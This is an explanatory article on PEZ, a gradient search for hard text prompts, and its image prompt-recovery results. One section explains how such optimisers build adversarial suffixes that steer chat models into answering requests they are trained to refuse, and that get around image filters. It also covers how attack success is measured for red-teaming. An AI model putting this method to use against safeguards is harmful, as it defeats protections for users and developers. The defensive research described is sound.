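# PEZ: gradient search for hard prompts and its use in generating adversarial prompts

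## Background: tokens, embeddings and adversarial prompts

PEZ is an algorithm for finding prompts. A user supplies a model and a formula that scores the model's output, and PEZ searches for a short string of text that improves the score when given to the model as input. The search does not change the model's parameters.

Six researchers released PEZ in February 2023: Yuxin Wen, Neel Jain, John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, and Micah Goldblum of New York University. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presented it mainly as an aid to people who write prompts, for instance to find words that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. A short section on safety showed that the same search could get around a word filter. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and by then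 other researchers were testing PEZ as an attack on chat models.

The name PEZ comes from the phrase "hard Prompts made EaZy". According to Replicate's *Hard Prompts Made Easy* page, which hosts the official code, the PEZ candy dispenser inspired the name. It does not stand for "Prompt Engineering via Zero-shot", and the method is unrelated to zero-shot prompting, which means giving a model a task without any worked examples.

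### From text to numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A separate program first splits the text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rare word breaks into several fragments, and punctuation marks and emojis have their own tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of often several thousand numbers). A text of n tokens becomes a grid of n rows, and the rest of the model's computation starts from that grid.

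To search for a prompt one also needs a measure of success. A loss function condenses the model's behaviour into a single number, and lower is better. For language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted output:

L(P) = −log p(Y | P, X)

Here P is the prompt, X is the rest of the input, and Y is the desired output. If the model gives Y a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it falls to about 0.11. With many examples, the loss is the average over all of them.

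The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the prompt's embeddings, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the embeddings therefore lowers the loss slightly, and gradient descent repeats this step many times. Developers train models this way by adjusting the weights. Prompt search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

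### Hard and soft prompts

A hard prompt is made of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so anyone can type it. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, including ones that match no row of the embedding matrix.

Soft prompts are far easier to optimise. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a block of vectors in front of the embedded input and trained only those. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, prompts trained for the 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL did as well as retraining the whole model. A five-vector prompt for that model contains 20,480 numbers, and even a single vector gave strong results. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes this method as converting the discrete problem of finding the best hard prompt into a continuous one.

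*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares real tokens with free vectors on one objective. The experimenters wanted a 20-token suffix that would push the internal activations of two small open models towards a state associated with answering in German. When they replaced the 20 real tokens with 20 free vectors and ran 150 steps of gradient descent, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 29 of 30 test prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 28. The search over real tokens had done worse, which they attribute to the restriction to tokens. At twice the steering strength, Qwen3-1.7B dropped to 21 of 30 because it began to return empty outputs. A loss only approximates the intended behaviour, so an optimiser can lower it without producing that behaviour.

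Soft prompts are difficult to use outside the model they were trained on. Chat windows and commercial programming interfaces accept only text, so users cannot submit a soft prompt's vectors through them. Models also differ in the length of their embeddings and in what a given direction in the embedding space represents. Wen and colleagues trained a soft prompt that let GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, classify the sentiment of film reviews with 93.35% accuracy, about five points above their best hard prompts, but they could not transfer it to any other model. In their image experiments, they fitted prompts to pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and passed the prompts to an image generator. Although the generator uses the same text encoder, the soft prompts scored only 0.408 for similarity to the original pictures on one dataset, against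 0.697 for PEZ's hard prompts of the same length.

Wen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call moving a soft prompt between models impossible. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, reports a transfer between two closely related models. Soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, raised the average object detection score of the newer Qwen3.5-9B from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100 without any changes to the prompts. The same prompts had added 3.9 points on the original model. A soft prompt can therefore keep some of its benefit if the embeddings have the same length and the models share a lineage, but most of the benefit is lost.

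A hard prompt has none of these restrictions, so one can edit it by hand, join it to another prompt or paste it into a different system. Wen and colleagues describe their hard prompts as human-readable, which means that the prompts consist of real tokens that a person can read and type in again, though they may not form sentences. They call the prompts a mix of real words and gibberish. One prompt that PEZ recovered from a picture contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the picture, next to fragments that belong to no language. Their prompts for classifying text were not coherent English either.

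### Why the search is difficult

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt can be any of 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Changing one token at a time leaves far fewer options to test, but each string still has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible replacements. Testing each one takes a run of the model, and after the best replacement is made, the new string has another 640,000 to test.

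One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all 20 positions at once, but using it to choose tokens is difficult for two reasons. First, token embeddings are isolated points in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, so a small step along the gradient from one of them leads to a vector that no text can produce. Second, the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Swapping one token for another is a larger change, and the resulting loss may be very different from an estimate based on the gradient.

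### Rounding a finished soft prompt

One shortcut to a hard prompt is to fully train a soft prompt, ignoring the vocabulary, and then replace each vector with the nearest token embedding, hoping that the resulting text will behave much like the vectors. The replacement step is called projection.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, gave strong reasons to doubt it. They picked 62 texts unrelated to the task, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences from a large corpus. For each text they trained a soft prompt on GPT-2 Large. The loss had one term for accuracy on a classification task and another, weighted at 0.01, for the distance between the prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text. Across five classification datasets, the resulting prompts lost roughly 1 to 2% of their accuracy relative to unconstrained soft prompts, while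 their nearest tokens reproduced the irrelevant text almost word for word. One prompt classified film reviews on a five-step scale with 50.5% accuracy, matching the unconstrained prompts, even though its nearest tokens spelled out a line of C++ code. Steering the vectors towards a correct description of the task gave no advantage over steering them towards irrelevant text.

The geometry explains how this can happen. Every point within r/2 of a token's embedding projects to that token, where r is the distance to the nearest other token's embedding. This ball contains infinitely many points, and the layers above can respond quite differently to them. Projection erases the differences between these points, and those differences may be what makes the soft prompt work. Larger models seem to make better use of these differences, since the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2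 to 0.2% on the largest.

Wen and colleagues cite this work for the claim that rounding a well-trained soft prompt strongly degrades its performance. The evidence does not fully support that claim, because Khashabi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the vectors, not of the rounded text. They also trained their prompts to sit near misleading tokens, which proves that such prompts exist but does not show how an ordinary soft prompt would perform after rounding.

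A later, direct test supports a milder form of the claim. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* replaced each vector of its trained soft prompts with the nearest text token and reran the detection tasks on nine sets of images. The average score was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the soft prompt and 9.9 with the rounded prompt. The rounded prompt kept about a third of the gain on six of the sets and did worse than no prompt on two, and every version scored zero on the ninth. The soft prompts were only one to three vectors long, and their training started from the embedding of a blank space.

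In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained a ten-vector prompt for each of four arithmetic tasks, two in addition and two in multiplication. With these prompts, the model gave the exact answer in 86 to 100% of cases. All 40 vectors had the same nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, a rare symbol from musical notation. Rounding would therefore turn all four prompts into the same string, and they would no longer distinguish addition from multiplication.

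Wen and colleagues concluded that a search for hard prompts has to use real tokens while it runs. PEZ does this by computing each gradient at the tokens nearest to its current vectors.

### Attacks and how researchers measure them

With a different loss function, a program that searches for a good description of a picture can search for an adversarial prompt, an input chosen to make a model behave against its developer's intention. With an image generator, the attacker may want a picture that the provider's filter should block. With a chat model, the attacker usually wants an answer to a request that the model's training should make it refuse, and often leaves the request unchanged but appends an adversarial suffix, a string of optimised tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability of a target string, typically the opening words of a compliant reply, on the assumption that a model that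 has begun to comply will continue. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method researchers most often compare with PEZ, also uses such targets.

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. Developers have this access to their own models, and everyone has it to models whose weights are public. An outsider who wants to attack a closed model must optimise the prompt on an open one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on a model or task it wasn't optimised for. The distinction between hard and soft prompts matters for security because only hard prompts can be entered in a text box.

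The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge, either a person or another program, decides that the attack worked. The ASR means little without a baseline, such as the rate at which the model complies when the same requests are sent with no attack added, a condition called the direct request. If a model already complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests in that condition, an attack with an ASR of 25% has raised compliance by only five percentage points. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, since a lenient judge or an easier set of requests raises them.

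Developers and researchers generate adversarial prompts to find a model's weaknesses before release. Testers who write prompts by hand cover the weaknesses that occur to them, whereas an optimiser can find strings that no person would think of. Testers can also use an optimiser to compare defences on the same repeatable test. Optimised prompts can also show how easily a behaviour can be elicited. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes counting how many trained vectors a model needs before it displays a given behaviour, and treats a behaviour that appears after a single vector as trivially accessible. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the optimiser may have been too weak to find a prompt that exists. The German experiment suggests that the latter can happen when a search is limited to real tokens.

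## How the PEZ algorithm works

PEZ keeps both a soft prompt P of M vectors and its projection, the hard prompt P′. It gives the model only P′ as input and carries only P over from one step to the next.

### The update rule

Wen and colleagues start the search from M embeddings drawn from the model's own embedding matrix, so the prompt begins as a string of real tokens. Each step then has three parts:

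1. Project the soft prompt: P′ = Proj(P)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the projected prompt: g = ∇L(P′)
3. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt: P ← P − γg

The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. After T steps, PEZ projects P one last time and returns the resulting tokens. If the task has many examples, each step uses a small random batch of them and attaches the prompt to each one. In that case, g is the gradient of the average loss over the batch.

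Writing out all the steps in one line shows what P contains:

P after T steps = P at the start − γ(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

P is a running total of every gradient so far, scaled by the learning rate. It doesn't need to work as a soft prompt, because the model never runs on it. This is the main difference between PEZ and rounding a finished soft prompt.

PEZ projects each of the M positions separately, but one update moves all of them, so several tokens can change in the same step. Each row of g estimates the effect of a small change at one position with the other tokens fixed. When two tokens change together, their joint effect can differ from the sum of the separate estimates, and PEZ does not check for this before updating.

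### Straight-through gradients

The gradient of L(Proj(P)) with respect to P is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in P nearly always leaves the nearest tokens the same, so P′ and the loss don't change either. An optimiser that used this gradient would never update P.

PEZ avoids this problem by ignoring the projection when it computes the gradient. It runs the model on the real tokens in P′, takes the gradient there, and applies it to P. This is called a "straight-through gradient" because it passes through the projection unchanged. The approximation is good only if the slope of the loss at P′ resembles the slope at P.

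Some later papers classify PEZ as projected gradient descent. The textbook version of that method has the following update:

P ← Proj(P − γ∇L(P))

In projected gradient descent, the projected point replaces the current point, and whatever the projection removed is lost. PEZ uses the projected point only to compute the gradient. The usual convergence proofs for projected gradient descent also assume that the set of allowed points is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Token embeddings are isolated points, so the proofs would not cover a search over tokens in any case.

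Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, call PEZ a version of projected gradient descent, but correctly add that its path may leave the set of real tokens. Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, group PEZ with methods that work on hard tokens and criticize these methods for not using gradients from earlier steps. The criticism is fair for methods that restart from the rounded prompt at every step, but not for PEZ, since P is the sum of those earlier gradients. They also object that a soft prompt may have little connection to its projection. This does apply to PEZ, because every update relies on a gradient measured at the projection being useful at the soft prompt.

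### Methods that project after every step

Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with two reprojection methods, meaning optimisers that project after every step and continue from the projected point. AutoPrompt-SGD is their simplified version of an older method, AutoPrompt, which uses the gradient to pick candidate tokens and then runs the model on each of them. The simplified version skips those extra runs and takes an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection:

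P ← Proj(P − η∇L(P))

Here, η is the learning rate. Wen and colleagues first considered a version of AutoPrompt with a single candidate per step, but AutoPrompt-SGD was more accurate on film reviews.

FluentPrompt comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. It adds random noise to the same update:

P ← Proj(P − η∇L(P) + √(2ηβ) z)

The vector z is random Gaussian noise, and β sets its strength at a given step. Gradient descent with this kind of noise is called Langevin dynamics. Shi and colleagues used it because plain gradient descent from one starting point gives a single prompt, and they wanted a varied set of effective and fluent prompts to study what the prompts had in common.

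### A worked example

A model with three tokens, whose one-dimensional embeddings are 0, 1 and 2, shows how the update rules differ. The loss is (p − 2)²/2, so token 2 is the best prompt and the gradient at p is p − 2. Both searches start at token 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

At token 0 the gradient is −2, so AutoPrompt-SGD moves to 0.2. The nearest token to 0.2 is 0, so the projection returns the search to 0, and every later step repeats this.

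PEZ computes the same gradient and also moves to 0.2, but it keeps that value. The nearest token is still 0, so the next two gradients are also −2, and p rises to 0.4 and then 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token is 1, where the gradient is −1, so p then rises by 0.1 per step.

| Step | AutoPrompt-SGD before rounding | Its token | PEZ: value of p | Its token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
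| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 (a tie) |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

At step 13, PEZ reaches token 2, where the gradient is zero, so p stays at 1.6 for the rest of the run. The soft prompt never reaches the minimum of the loss, but it doesn't need to, because the final projection returns token 2.

AutoPrompt-SGD works with a larger learning rate. At a rate of 0.6, the first step goes from 0 to 1.2, which rounds to 1, and the second goes from 1 to 1.6, which rounds to 2. Each step must cover more than half the distance to the next token, which requires a rate above 0.25 at token 0 and above 0.5 at token 1, where the gradient is half as large. At a rate of 0.3 the search stops at token 1, so a rate that works at the start of a run can be too small later, when the gradient has shrunk.

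FluentPrompt's noise helps at moderate rates. With β = 1 and a rate of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and an update from token 0 lands past the halfway point roughly one time in four. Once the search reaches token 2, the same noise can move it off again, with a chance of about 13% per step, unless β falls during the run. At a rate of 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.045 and the halfway point is 11 standard deviations away, so FluentPrompt stays on token 0, like AutoPrompt-SGD.

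### The effect of the learning rate

Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but projection still undoes any step shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token. If a method reprojects after every step, its smallest workable learning rate depends on how far apart the model's embeddings are and how steep the loss is at the current prompt. PEZ accumulates its steps, so only their sum has to cross a boundary between tokens.

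Wen and colleagues tested this on image prompts with learning rates from 0.001 to 100. They report that PEZ performed reliably over the whole range. AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt were sensitive to the rate, and at low rates their scores fell towards that of a random prompt. We would expect this from the worked example, because a search that never leaves its random starting tokens returns them unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper, they also noted that the learning rates at which FluentPrompt works vary a lot from model to model.

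At the upper end of the range of learning rates, P ends up very far from all the embeddings. The nearest token is then effectively the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with P, meaning the one that points most strongly in P's direction. Multiplying the rate by ten makes P about ten times longer without changing its direction, so PEZ picks mostly the same tokens. This may explain why its results stop depending on the rate, but not why they stay good. A reprojection method with a huge rate also picks tokens by inner product, but it uses only the negative of the latest gradient because it has discarded the earlier ones.

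PEZ's robustness to the learning rate saves users from tuning it, but does not make its best prompts much better. With tuned rates, both reprojection methods came within 0.02 of PEZ's similarity score on all four sets of images. Wen and colleagues also found that PEZ improved faster than AutoPrompt-SGD over 1,000 steps for prompts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, taking the best of three rates (0.1, 1 and 10) for each method at each point. Taking the best of three rates is fairer than comparing the methods at a single rate, but three widely spaced values are still a coarse search for a method that is sensitive to the choice.

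### Origins in networks with binary weights

Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values. In *BinaryConnect* (2015), Courbariaux, Bengio and David trained image classifiers with weights of −1 or +1. Such weights turn many multiplications into additions and subtractions, which makes specialised hardware cheaper. Their training procedure stores a real number w for every weight. It rounds w to −1 or +1, runs the network forwards and backwards with the rounded value, and then applies the resulting gradient to the stored w. PEZ uses the same update for prompt vectors instead of weights, and rounds each vector to the nearest token instead of to −1 or +1.

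Courbariaux and colleagues explain the need for the stored number much as the worked example does. Gradient descent makes many tiny changes, which a variable with only two values cannot record. The stored number also averages out noise in the gradients, each of which is a rough estimate from a small batch of examples. Wen and colleagues claim the same benefit for PEZ, which also uses batches.

Binary weights did not make the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the version that always rounds to the nearest value had a test error of 9.90%, compared with 10.64% for the same network with ordinary weights. Rounding may not work as well for prompts. Courbariaux and colleagues point out that a unit in a neural network adds up many weighted inputs, so rounding errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. A prompt of eight tokens has only eight vectors,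 each rounded to one of tens of thousands of tokens, so errors are much less likely to cancel.

Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, looked into why training with a stored continuous copy works better than training with rounded weights alone. One of them, Tom Goldstein, later worked on PEZ. They distinguish three update rules, where Q stands for rounding and α is the learning rate:

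| Rule | Update | Counterpart in prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rounding | w ← Q(w − α∇f(w)), with Q rounding to the nearest value | AutoPrompt-SGD |
| Stochastic rounding | the same, with Q rounding up or down at random | none of the three; closest to FluentPrompt |
| BinaryConnect | w ← w − α∇f(Q(w)) | PEZ |

Wen and colleagues write that reprojecting between gradient steps is called stochastic rounding in this literature, but projecting to the nearest token is deterministic rounding. Under stochastic rounding, a value of 0.2 becomes 1 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise, so the search in the worked example would leave token 0 after five steps on average. Li and colleagues note briefly that with deterministic rounding, the weights may never change if the updates are much smaller than the gap between allowed values.

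Most of Li and colleagues' analysis concerns stochastic rounding, which fails in a subtler way. In ordinary gradient descent, a large learning rate lets the search explore widely, and a small one lets it settle near a good solution. With stochastic rounding, a rate ten times smaller makes moves ten times rarer but doesn't change the relative odds of moving in each direction, so the search slows down without becoming more selective. They showed this on a one-dimensional loss with three valleys, running each method for a million iterations. As they lowered the rate from 1 to 0.001, BinaryConnect spent more of its time at the lowest valley, while stochastic rounding remained spread out.

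The convergence theorems give no guarantee for PEZ, because they assume a convex loss and a language model's loss is not convex. For BinaryConnect, they also apply to the stored number w, while a prompt search outputs only the rounded value. Li and colleagues say they cannot bound the rounded value because it may never settle.

### When the tokens keep flipping

A second example shows PEZ failing to settle. The tokens are now at 0 and 1, and the loss is (p − 0.45)²/2. Token 0 is the better prompt, with a loss of about 0.101 compared with 0.151 for token 1. The gradient is −0.45 at token 0 and +0.55 at token 1.

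With p starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, PEZ raises p by 0.045 per step. At step 12, p reaches 0.54 and the token becomes 1. The gradient then reverses direction, p drops to 0.485, and the token becomes 0 again. The token keeps flipping at nearly every step until the run ends, while p stays near 0.5. Over a long run, the token is 0 in 55% of steps and 1 in 45%, because the increases and decreases in p cancel at those proportions. If the run stops at an arbitrary step, there is therefore a 45% chance that the final projection returns token 1, the worse token. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 delays the first flip to step 112 but doesn't prevent the flipping.

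The trouble comes from using the gradient at one token to move towards another. At token 0, the gradient correctly shows that increasing p slightly would lower the loss. If the slope stayed the same up to token 1, the loss would drop by 0.45, to below zero, which is impossible for a square. Instead, it rises by 0.05, because the slope reverses at 0.45, between the two tokens, where PEZ never evaluates the loss. A language model's loss can change in far more complicated ways between two tokens. GCG deals with the problem by running the model on each candidate before it accepts a swap.

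The example also contradicts a result by Li and colleagues. They state that for a quadratic loss and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the number stored by BinaryConnect converges to the true minimum with both kinds of rounding. With nearest-value rounding, which PEZ uses, p in this example ends up at 0.5 instead of 0.45, even with their shrinking rate, because the pushes can only balance at the boundary between the tokens. With stochastic rounding the claim holds here, because at p = 0.45 the search would pick token 1 in 45% of cases and the average push would be zero.

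Flipping also occurs outside toy examples. Courbariaux and colleagues observed that some of their stored weights seemed stuck around 0, between −1 and +1. Williams and colleagues ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and found that it swung widely around good prompts. Its average prompt during a run was much worse than with the other optimisers they tested, but its best prompts were about as good.

The remedy is to record the best prompt seen so far and return that one. The published algorithm instead projects the last value of P, but actual implementations do more. A copy of the demo code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, sets up variables for the best similarity and the best text before the loop starts. It scores the projected prompt against all the target images, even if the gradient comes from a random subset of them. Scoring on all the data is sensible because a prompt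 may look best on one small batch only because that batch was easy. In the text experiments, Wen and colleagues tested the current prompt every 100 steps on 5,000 held-out examples and used the results to decide when to stop. If the tokens change at almost every step, this schedule leaves most of the prompts that PEZ produces untested.

The flipping is somewhat useful if PEZ keeps a record of the best prompt it has found. In the second example, AutoPrompt-SGD never moves at a learning rate of 0.1, so it returns whichever token it started with. PEZ visits both tokens from either starting point, so it can return the better one. Williams and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for real prompts, with PEZ better at exploring the space and methods that test individual swaps, such as GCG, better at refining a prompt.

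### Cost, settings and the fluency term

Each step of PEZ takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The projection adds little computation. It compares every vector in P with the whole embedding matrix, but these comparisons do not involve the rest of the model, and a graphics card can compute them together. Recording the best prompt also adds little if the loss from the forward pass serves as the score, but it adds more if each prompt has to be scored on a separate set of examples. By comparison, the version of GCG that Williams and colleagues tested evaluates 512 candidates per step.

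For images, Wen and colleagues ran 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 on a single workstation graphics card. They used the optimiser AdamW instead of the plain update P ← P − γg. AdamW averages recent gradients and rescales each coordinate, so a typical step is roughly the size of the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. It also shrinks P slightly at every step. The gradient is still computed at P′, but the step counts in the two examples above would differ with AdamW. The public demo on Hugging Face defaults to 8 tokens and 1,000 steps, and allows at most 3,000 steps.

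For text classification, they switched to Adafactor, a related optimiser, with batches of 32 examples. They tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ and reported the best result. For the reprojection methods, which need longer steps, they tried 1, 3 and 10. These runs started from the tokens of the class labels instead of random ones, but all the tokens changed during the search.

The text experiments also had an optional second term in the loss, which rewards prompts that a language model finds probable:

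L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ L_fluency

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the task loss counts, and larger values favour prompts with lower perplexity. Wen and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues in setting λ to about 0.003, so one unit of task loss counted as much as 332 units of fluency loss. They raised it to 0.03 in experiments with only two or four training examples per class. Computing the fluency loss requires a model that assigns probabilities to text. CLIP does not do this, so the image experiments used the similarity loss alone.

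The result of a PEZ run depends on its starting tokens, because the search follows local gradients and can settle on a prompt that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Repeating the search from several random starting points and keeping the prompt with the lowest loss reduces this risk. In the image experiments, using five starts instead of one raised the average similarity scores by about 0.01 but took five times as much computation.

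## Recovering prompts from images

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ mainly on prompt inversion, the task of finding a text that makes an image generator produce images like a given one. The loss for this task comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a feature vector. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on a large collection of captioned images, so that an image's vector is more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of unrelated captions.

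Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

S(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The loss for a prompt P and a target picture x is then

L(P, x) = 1 − S(f(P), g(x))

where f is the text encoder and g is the image encoder. The picture stays the same throughout the search, so the program computes g(x) only once. After that, each step of PEZ runs just the text encoder, forwards and backwards.

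The search compares the prompt's CLIP features with the picture's, without running the image generator. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually, running a large network at every step. A gradient through the whole process would have to pass back through all of those runs and would depend on the starting noise. Wen and colleagues avoided this by using a CLIP model, OpenCLIP-ViT/H, that has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. The method assumes that if a prompt's features point in the same direction as the picture's, the generator should receive roughly the right description. The loss does not test this assumption because it does not measure the generated image.

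A later method, PH2P, does compute gradients through the generator, but only at selected steps. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that PEZ took 191 seconds to recover a prompt, while PH2P took 35,293 seconds, or nearly ten hours.

### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from each of four datasets: LAION (images from the internet), MS COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). For each picture, they optimised an 8-token prompt, gave it to Stable Diffusion 2, and measured how similar the generated picture was to the original. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

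OpenCLIP-ViT/G, a larger model not used in the search, computed the similarity scores. If the search model had also computed them, prompts that exploited its quirks would have scored higher. The two models come from the same project, however, so they may still share some quirks.

The main comparison was with CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool for the same task. It writes a caption with BLIP, a captioning model, then adds the keywords that best match the image until the prompt reaches CLIP's limit of 77 tokens. The keywords come from a bank of 5,265 artist names and about 101,000 phrases that people use in prompts.

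| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 32 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
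| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| CLIP Interrogator without captions | about 77 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.737 |
| PEZ limited to the keyword bank | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |

PEZ's lead over the better of the two reprojection methods is only 0.006 to 0.009. This lead is probably not due to the random seeds, since the scores had standard deviations of 0.005 or less across the five runs. But in practice the choice of optimiser matters about as much as a few extra attempts, because the lead is no larger than the gain from using five random starts instead of one.

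CLIP Interrogator scored higher than PEZ on three of the four datasets, but it needed a captioning model, a keyword bank and almost ten times as many tokens. When both were limited to 8 tokens, PEZ scored much higher. That comparison is somewhat unfair because CLIP Interrogator begins with a full caption, which leaves little room for keywords. CLIP Interrogator's biggest lead, on Lexica.art, is partly due to its bank, which contains most of the phrases in that dataset's prompts. When Wen and colleagues restricted PEZ's projection to tokens from the bank, its Lexica.art score rose from 0.711 to 0.740. PEZ scored higher on Celeb-A, where they point out that the bank has few words for real human faces.

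The recovered prompts also contained tokens that seemed irrelevant but affected the picture. One prompt, for a surfer inside a breaking wave, included "regrann", which is not an English word. Without it, the generator sometimes added a second person or drew the surfboard broken. Other odd tokens in the same prompt made no difference.

### Longer prompts and overfitting

Wen and colleagues varied the prompt length from 4 to 64 tokens. The loss fell with every increase, as expected, because more tokens give PEZ more freedom to match the picture's features. But the generated pictures did not keep improving, and prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best results. Wen and colleagues call this overfitting. Beyond some point, extra tokens improve the match with CLIP's image encoder without making the generated picture more similar to the original. The effect is small, since all the scores in this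 test lie within roughly 0.04 of one another.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, reran PEZ with prompts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens on the same four kinds of pictures, using a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion 2. Similarity scores were nearly the same at 16 and 32 tokens but lower at 64 on every dataset. The drop was largest on Celeb-A, from 0.622 to 0.584, and smallest on Lexica.art, from 0.743 to 0.728. Williams and colleagues found no significant effect of length on PEZ for prompts of 8 or more tokens. Their printed examples have 20 tokens, so the two results are compatible if scores start to fall only beyond 32 tokens.

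Long prompts can work well. Kim and colleagues' own method, Visually Guided Decoding (VGD), uses a language model to write the prompt and CLIP to score the candidate continuations, and its pictures became more similar to the originals as the prompts grew from 16 to 64 tokens. The language model allows only plausible text, which leaves less room for strings that score well with CLIP but don't help the generator. The results for PEZ with the keyword bank support this explanation. Limiting the search to fewer candidate tokens cannot improve the best achievable loss, yet it improved the pictures on all four datasets.

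### Styles, combinations and shorter prompts

The same search can also help copy an artist's style or combine two pictures. To copy a style, Wen and colleagues optimised one prompt on several pictures by the same artist and inserted it into a template such as "a tiger in the style of ...". The generator then produced images of tigers, Paris streets or rockets in something close to that style. To combine two unrelated pictures, such as a painting of horses on a beach and a forest at sunset, they joined the prompts recovered from each, which produced scenes with elements of both. For both uses they show a handful of examples and no measurements, so it is unclear how often either works.

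Prompt distillation shortens an existing prompt. The target is now a text instead of a picture, and the loss compares the two prompts through the text encoder:

L = 1 − S(f(P_target), f(P))

Shortening prompts is useful because CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, and handwritten prompts often contain redundant phrases. Wen and colleagues report that the long and short prompts produced highly similar images even when the short prompt had less than 30% of the original tokens. Prompts of three or four tokens could still preserve the main concept.

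They also pasted several recovered prompts into Midjourney, a commercial generator whose weights are not public. The generated images showed recognisably the same subjects as the target pictures, and joined prompts worked there too. These are again selected examples without scores, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the prompts transfer to a closed model.

Liu and colleagues gave the recovered prompts to three open image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and PixArt-α. On MS COCO the PEZ prompts scored 0.725, 0.729 and 0.712 respectively, and on LAION the scores were just as close together. PixArt-α reads its prompts with a T5 language model instead of CLIP, so the prompts must contain information that a different text encoder can use. This information probably comes from the recognisable words in them.

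Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, had less success with PEZ prompts on two other commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0. They judged that the pictures often missed the intended concept, though this too rests on a few examples.

### PEZ against other discrete optimisers

Williams and colleagues wanted to know which optimiser recovers prompts best and whether CLIP is a good guide for the search. They compared PEZ with three other methods that search over real tokens:

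- GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist the single-token swaps that it tests.
- Random search, which also tries single-token swaps but picks them blindly.
- AutoDAN, which builds a prompt from left to right, one token at a time. They ran it with and without a language prior, a term that favours tokens GPT-2 considers likely.

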